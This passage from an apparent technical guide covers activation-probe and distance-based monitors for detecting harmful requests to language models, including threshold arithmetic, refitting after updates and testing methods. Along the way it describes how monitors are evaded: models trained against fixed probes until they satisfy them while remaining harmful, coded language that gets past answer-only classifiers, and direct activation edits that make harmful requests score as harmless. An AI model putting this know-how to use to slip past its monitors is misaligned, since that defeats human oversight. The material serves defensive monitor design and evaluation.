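A small neural network can draw a curved boundary, so it could separate activations at 2 and −2 from those at 0 with a single score. However, its performance depends on the random numbers used to start training. The Gemini researchers trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical start. The choice of design mattered more. With typical starts, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe averaged over all tokens.

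Another option is to find one subspace for all the categories and fit a simple classifier within it. *TrajGuard* uses principal component analysis for this, then measures whether an activation is closer to typical harmless or typical malicious ones. A shared subspace can help categories with few examples benefit from the others. But the subspace could miss a rare category that lies along a direction with little overall variation.

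### Distance from normal activity

A monitor can also do without harmful examples and flag any activation that is far from the usual harmless ones. This is attractive because nobody has examples of attacks that don't exist yet. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much harmless activations vary in each direction. After rescaling the activations along k uncorrelated directions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its square is

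D² = x₁² + … + xₖ²

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a linear probe trained on harmful examples. On Llama 3 8B, the distance had an AUROC of 0.913 and the probe 0.972. They raised the distance's AUROC to 0.937 by grouping similar harmless inputs and measuring the distance to the nearest group, using only the features that harmless inputs activate most often. On five other models, this method reached between 0.76 and 0.92, while the probe reached at least 0.98.

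The activations contained information about whether a request was harmful, but the distance did not use it well. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* found the same pattern. A distance-based score covering all layers flagged between 27% and 92% of plainly harmful requests, depending on the model, while a classifier trained on the same activations reached an AUROC of at least 0.986. By contrast, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses a single direction, measuring the angle between an activation and the direction in which harmless activations vary most.

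### What each added direction costs

Suppose a developer has ten probes, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and raises an alarm if any of them fires. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

To keep the total false alarm rate of a ten-probe monitor at 1%, each probe can have a rate of only about 0.1%. The total would be lower if the probes made the same mistakes, but it can never exceed the sum of their separate rates, so setting each to 0.1% always keeps it within 1%.

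Stricter thresholds miss more attacks. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the harmful average is 3 standard deviations higher. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the probe catches 75% of harmful requests. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the probe catches only 46%.

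A monitor based on squared distance, D², loses even more sensitivity as directions are added. For harmless requests, D² has an average of k and a standard deviation of √(2k), where k is the number of directions, assuming independent standard normal coordinates. A harmful request that moves 3 standard deviations along one direction adds 9 to the average of D². With one direction, that shift is 6.4 times the standard deviation of D², which is √2. With 50 directions, noise from the other 49 raises the standard deviation to 10, so the same shift is only 0.9 times as large as the standard deviation and is hard to detect.

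The following figures are for a total false-positive rate of 1% and a shift of 3 standard deviations along one of the directions:

| Directions covered | False-positive rate of each separate probe | Caught by the matching probe | Shift divided by spread of D² | Caught by squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 75% | 6.4 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 46% | 2.0 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 29% | 0.9 | 8% |

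Covering more directions weakens detection along each one, whichever method the developer uses. Separate probes lose less sensitivity if one of them matches the direction in which an attack moves the activation. Squared distance (D²) works better when an attack moves the activation along many directions at once. A shift of 3 standard deviations along each of 50 directions would add 450 to D², which is 45 times the normal standard deviation of D².

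These losses are a reason to add a direction only when it catches requests that the existing ones miss, especially since the effort needed to evade the monitor grows only with the square root of the number of directions.

### Setting the thresholds

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe in the example above would catch 75 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would catch 46 and raise about 1,000. An operator who blocks flagged requests may need the stricter threshold, while one who sends them to a second classifier, as Anthropic and Google do, can use a looser one.

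A developer needs about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A monitor with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on that many requests (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer needs 3,000 requests for each type of traffic that matters.

Not all errors are equally serious. The Gemini researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks 2. Take a threshold that gives error rates of 0.5%, 12% and 10% in these three groups. Its weighted error is

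(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 12 + 2 × 10) / 57 ≈ 1.8%

A looser threshold with rates of 1.5%, 5% and 15% misses fewer than half as many attacks, but its weighted error is 2.3%. Under the rule, the stricter threshold would be selected because ordinary traffic carries so much of the weight. A service facing more dangerous misuse could reasonably use different weights.

A threshold can also fit the training attacks too closely. Das and Fioretto first chose one using held-out parts of their training data. With that threshold, the monitor took up to seven turns to catch all the attacks in two other styles. With a threshold of zero, it caught them all within five turns but raised slightly more false alarms.

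### Refitting after a model update

Further training can change both the direction a probe should use and the scores it gives. Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. Some probes in later layers still worked well, but accuracy fell at most layers. They recommend retraining the probes after every fine-tuning run, which takes little compute for linear probes.

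The problem is worse when developers train a model against the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this with probes kept fixed during training. The model soon satisfied them, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40. Harmful and harmless activations had both moved to the side that the fixed linear probe classified as safe, but they were still separable. When the researchers kept updating the linear probe, its direction turned by up to 90 degrees. Linear probes fitted from scratch after training had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89.

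After an update, the developer should run the refit check on the new model, retrain the probes, set the thresholds again and repeat the acceptance tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes making this easier by describing each activation relative to the same model's activations on 600 fixed prompts. A probe trained on these descriptions can transfer to another model, but the developer would still have to check its error rates there.

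### Tests on new categories and harmless data

Li and colleagues propose eleven tests, each linked to a particular claim about a probe. Eight concern prediction, two concern whether a direction causes the behaviour, and one measures the effect of changing the activations. Their own probes met five of the eight prediction requirements and only partly met the other three. The probes failed one of the causal tests on all four model families because three ways of measuring a direction's effect disagreed, so passing one test doesn't mean a probe will pass the others.

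To test a monitor on held-out categories, the developer removes one category from training, refits the probes and measures how well they detect that category at the threshold intended for use. Repeating this for every category gives a rough idea of how well the monitor would detect a kind of misuse nobody had thought of. Passing would show that the monitor detects something the categories share, but it could still miss a new category that differs more from the others than any in the data. A set of narrow probes may fail this test and still be useful for the categories it covers, as long as the operator doesn't claim that it covers others.

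In Checkervarty's results, training on real conversations of every kind except the one being tested gave 95% of the full improvement for high-stakes situations, 76% for harmful replies and 51% for following instructions.

The developer should also test the monitor on harmless data that differs from its training data, for example in language, length, format or subject. A distance-based monitor is especially likely to fail this test because it flags anything unusual. Passing would show that the false-positive rate holds for the kinds of traffic tested. The developer should report the rate for each kind separately, since an average can hide a high rate on one kind, such as the scientific requests that Anthropic's probe had trouble with.

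### Comparison with random subspaces

A developer who claims that particular directions matter should compare them with random ones by fitting the same type of probe within many random subspaces that have the same dimension as the chosen one and contain about as much variation. Beating chance is too easy a test because a probe in a random subspace can often do it too. Suppose harmful and harmless activations are 10 standard deviations apart in a space of 5,120 dimensions, with equal noise in all directions. A random subspace of 50 dimensions contains about 1% of the squared distance between them, so they are still about one standard deviation apart within it, which is enough for an AUROC of about 0.76.

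If the chosen subspace does much better than the random ones on new data, its directions carry more relevant information than their number alone would explain. This would not show that the model uses those directions or that an attacker would find them hard to avoid. If the random subspaces do just as well, the monitor may still work, but the developer has no evidence that the chosen directions are better than random ones. Fitting probes to shuffled labels is another useful control, since any success there must come from chance or a mistake in the test.

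### Attacks by people who did not build the monitor

A monitor's developers tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, so outsiders should run the adaptive tests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* acknowledges that its attacks were not adapted to the probes and therefore can't establish that the trained models are secure.

Who tests the monitor also matters. Paid testers of an earlier Anthropic system, which used a small classifier followed by a larger one, never found an attack that drew detailed answers to all their test questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

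Testers can create a useful worst case by changing activations directly. Li and colleagues did this and made harmful requests score below harmless ones in all ten configurations they tested. Changes designed for one probe also worked against another probe at the same place in the model in all six configurations where they tried this, so adding more probes at that place may give little extra protection.

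If the monitor passes a test by outsiders, the result shows that people with a certain amount of knowledge, access and time failed to evade it. A report should state all three, because a hundred hours of failed guessing without access to the probes is much weaker evidence that the monitor is hard to evade than a hundred hours of failed attempts with full access.

### An independent check on the text

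A separate classifier that reads only the text can catch mistakes that come from the activations or from how the probes read them. This classifier should see the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that when a classifier saw only the answer, attackers could get past it by having the model use coded language that made sense only alongside the request.

The most useful figure is how often both checks miss the same request, because a second check adds nothing if it repeats the first one's mistakes. A low rate on the attacks tested would not rule out other shared errors, particularly if the same language model labelled the training data for both.

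The text classifier needs checking too. In Li and colleagues' tests of whether models give in to a user's pressure, two language-model judges agreed well (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but a third judge's agreement with them was only 0.24 and 0.28. The choice of comparison can also make a monitor look better than it is. Li and colleagues' probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385 in AUROC, but the best single judge beat the probes by 0.010 at predicting unsafe behaviour.

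Reviewers should therefore read some of the conversations that the monitor passed. They will learn little from a random sample if misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average, even if the monitor caught nothing. Reviewers will find more of the monitor's mistakes by starting with the passed conversations that the text classifier rated most suspicious.
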